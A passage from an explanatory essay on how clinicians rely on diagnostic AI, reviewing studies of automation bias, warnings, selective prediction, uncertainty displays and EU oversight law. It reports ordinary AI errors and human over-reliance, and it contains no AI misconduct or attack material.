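Sometimes the machine is also more accurate than the person who would replace it. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

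A system that is right 83% of the time makes about 17 errors in 100 cases, and the chance of at least one error in the first ten cases is 84%. Suppose a hospital abandoned the system at its first error, after about six cases on average, and went back to physicians who were right 36% of the time. The hospital would make about 61 errors in 100 cases, compared with 17 if it had kept the system.

That calculation applies only if the simulated results carry over to real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Real patients may forget symptoms, refuse tests or get worse while waiting for results. A generalist would also refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so 36% may be the wrong figure for the alternative. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, at 80%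 against 47%.

The system's accuracy also depends heavily on the AI model it runs on, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), so a hospital that used a different model couldn't assume the same results. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An accurate machine does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or not known how to ask for it.

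Later results are more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### When clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and follow advice they should reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

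If these radiologists had been checking the machine, *d* would have been between about 0.2 and 0.46, well below the 0.8 in the worked example. Real figures may differ, because the AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often after its perfect start.

Training in how to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group given recommendations with no planted errors scored 84.9%, while the group given deliberate errors for three of the six patients scored 73.3%.

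The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Half of the cases contained planted errors, so physicians may have lost about 28 points on those cases, assuming their performance on the others didn't change. Participants didn't have to consult the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

People find a wrong answer harder to resist when a source seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones.

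In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers appeared to have support, so the questions where the AI's answer seemed supported may also have been harder. Still, consulting the AI led the physicians who changed their answers to give up correct ones.

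The same physicians also ignored good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time. Telling them to trust the AI less might have led them to keep some of the 23 correct answers they abandoned, but also some of the 110 wrong answers they corrected.

Physicians can make better decisions with bad AI advice than without it, as long as they don't always follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases. Without AI, the physicians chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal in 47% of cases. This rose to 56% when an AI recommended a single treatment, although always following the recommendation would have resulted in only 32%.

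The improvement over physicians without AI was not statistically significant, but these physicians didn't follow the AI blindly. When its advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Some wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Still, they chose the AI's exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians would have, and this tendency was not significantly weaker when the recommendation was poor.

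Reliance should also depend on how hard an output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to verify. The reliance rule partly justifies this deference, because a higher *c* raises the error rate below which one should accept an output unchecked. But the justification holds only if *L* is small. When an error could kill someone, even an hour-long check may be worth doing.

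### When outcomes don't correct the machine

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that doctors can miss a machine's errors even when they see what happens to patients. In two experiments, doctors saw 60 fictional patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. They decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well for both groups, so the classification was worthless.

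In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. The doctors then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| Drug | AI's classification | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
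| Effective | Barely sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Barely sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Doctors believed the AI's classification and acted on it, so they saw less evidence that it was wrong. On average, they withheld the useless drug from only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to show clearly that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

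Real doctors would usually know more about their patients, and they might be more suspicious of a system they knew was experimental. But the experiments suggest that a hospital can't count on staff to discover an error just by using the machine. Someone has to compare its outputs with what happens to patients who receive different treatment.

### Do warnings help?

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is easy but has mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with people who weren't medical experts. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. An AI labelled 60 images, including ten of a kind it always got wrong.

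In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. On images the AI mislabelled, the error rate was 13% among students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% among those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who had read neither. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors over accuracy, but the difference between the 13% and 20% error rates was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17%.

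The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the general warning and added a group who worked without AI. Everyone then classified more images with the AI switched off. These are the error rates on the kind of image that the AI got wrong:

| Group | First 60 images | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

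This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because only the group without a warning did significantly worse than the group who had worked alone. But the two groups who had used the AI didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

A user can know roughly how often a machine is wrong without knowing which outputs to reject. More than four fifths of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But they still accepted about a third of its wrong answers on images that people without AI rarely got wrong.

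### Measuring errors by type of case

A hospital can give its staff better information by measuring a machine's error rate separately for different kinds of cases. Suppose a machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, or 2%. If 900 of the cases are routine and 100 are complex, it might have made 9 errors in the routine cases (1%) and 11 in the complex ones (11%). If staff should accept outputs unchecked only when fewer than 5% are wrong, they should check the complex cases, but if they knew only the overall rate, they would check none.

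Sivaraman and colleagues found a difference like this when they tested their sepsis AI on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed its recommendations, using a score based on survival and changes in illness severity. Overall, the AI scored 2.97 points higher than the patients' clinicians. When the reasonable treatments for a patient varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower. The 1.43-point gap could be due to chance, but the AI performed significantly worse in these cases than in others.

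The hospital also has to divide cases in the right way. Among the most severely ill patients, the AI's estimated advantage was 2.37 points, about the same as for everyone else. The problem was with complex cases rather than severe ones, so a hospital that kept the AI away from the sickest patients would have missed it. These estimates come from old records and don't show what would have happened if clinicians had used the AI.

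### Limiting use after a failure

After a failure, a hospital can stop using a machine for the affected cases and keep it for the rest. In the example above, dropping the program only for complex cases would avoid 11 of its 20 errors while keeping it for 90% of patients. The hospital should do this only if it knows which cases the fault affects. Until then, it is safer to check every output or, if there is a good alternative, to suspend the machine.

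Hiding the unreliable outputs can create a new problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with severe breathing problems. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. An AI estimated how likely each condition was. For some clinicians, the researchers withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. The results for the affected decisions were:

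| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message in place of those predictions | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions kept them from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction.

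A hospital might avoid this by switching the whole tool off for the affected patients, so that nobody has to interpret missing output. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of an AI's output or none of it, and withholding the output reduced the harm from the AI's errors. Training may help too. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 for those who hadn't. But the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

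The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital doesn't yet know a new patient's correct diagnosis, so it would let some wrong predictions through.

### Showing uncertainty

A machine can also help its users by showing how likely each output is to be wrong. Under the reliance rule, they could then accept the safe outputs and spend their time on the doubtful ones.

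*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each recommendation. The colour showed the average rating that three different language models gave the recommendation. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

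The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure helped, because the same physicians saw both. If the models that set the traffic light's colour make the same mistake as the model they are rating, a green light on a wrong answer might mislead physicians as badly as the sources that seemed to support wrong answers in dermatology.

Explaining a machine's specific weakness can help people judge its individual outputs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom evaluate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some learned beforehand that the AI's prediction could change sharply if someone rotated, blurred or brightened the photo. Their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance more closely than the trust of people who had only seen examples of confident or unconfident predictions.

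The effect was modest, since the set of lesions people saw made much more difference to their ratings. People's judgments also didn't improve as they saw more cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them the true diagnoses.

### Keeping an independent check

A check is worth much less if the person doing it has already been swayed by the machine. A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own opinion before they see the output. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this kind of commitment reduced overreliance. It also gives the hospital a record of how often clinicians and the machine disagree, and who turns out to be right. (As described earlier, people also hold a hospital less responsible for an injury when a doctor has assessed the patient independently.)

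Recording an opinion first isn't always enough. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so, and they still gave up 15 of their 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. For serious decisions, when the clinician and the machine disagree, a hospital could ask a second clinician who sees the patient's information but neither earlier answer. This costs more than a simple review, but the hospital would pay for it only in those cases.

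Reviewing only the cases in which a machine and a doctor disagreed can't catch errors that both of them made. If each gets 10% of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, the figure could be close to 10%. A hospital should therefore also review some of the cases in which they agreed, and measure *d* directly by planting known errors in training exercises.

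### Deciding when to restore use

A hospital that restricts a machine after a failure needs to decide what evidence would justify using it normally again. It should decide this before it tests the repaired machine, so that it isn't tempted to lower the standard afterwards. Staff confidence is a poor guide, because an apology can raise trust without making the machine more reliable.

The number of correct outputs the hospital needs to see depends on the error rate it will accept. If the machine makes no errors in the test, 23 correct outputs are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 12.5%, but the same confidence in a rate below 1 in 8,000 takes about 24,000. In the updating model's example, a user's trust recovered fully after 16 successes, which is too few for either limit.

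The test cases should include many of the kind that caused the failure. If the machine went wrong on patients with an irregular heartbeat, thousands of correct readings from other patients would be little evidence that the developer had fixed the fault. The hospital can start with stored cases for which it knows the correct answers, which puts no patient at risk. It can then run the machine on new patients without showing the outputs to the staff treating them.

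Hospitals that will never see 24,000 suitable cases can still bring the machine back with an independent check on every output, if that works better than not using the machine. In the earlier comparison, the program was wrong 1% of the time, which was far too often to use it unchecked, but with a good check it led to smaller losses than the doctor alone.

### Legal duties on human oversight

European law relies on people to catch serious machine errors. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

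The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Vinas and colleagues interpret the Act as banning AI from operating autonomously in health care, but Article 14 requires effective oversight and does not require a person to approve every output.

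As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

Vicente and Matute criticise such laws for not defining adequate supervision. The Act requires someone to be able to catch a machine's errors but sets no minimum share they must catch. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that appoints a qualified supervisor still needs to measure how many errors that person catches.
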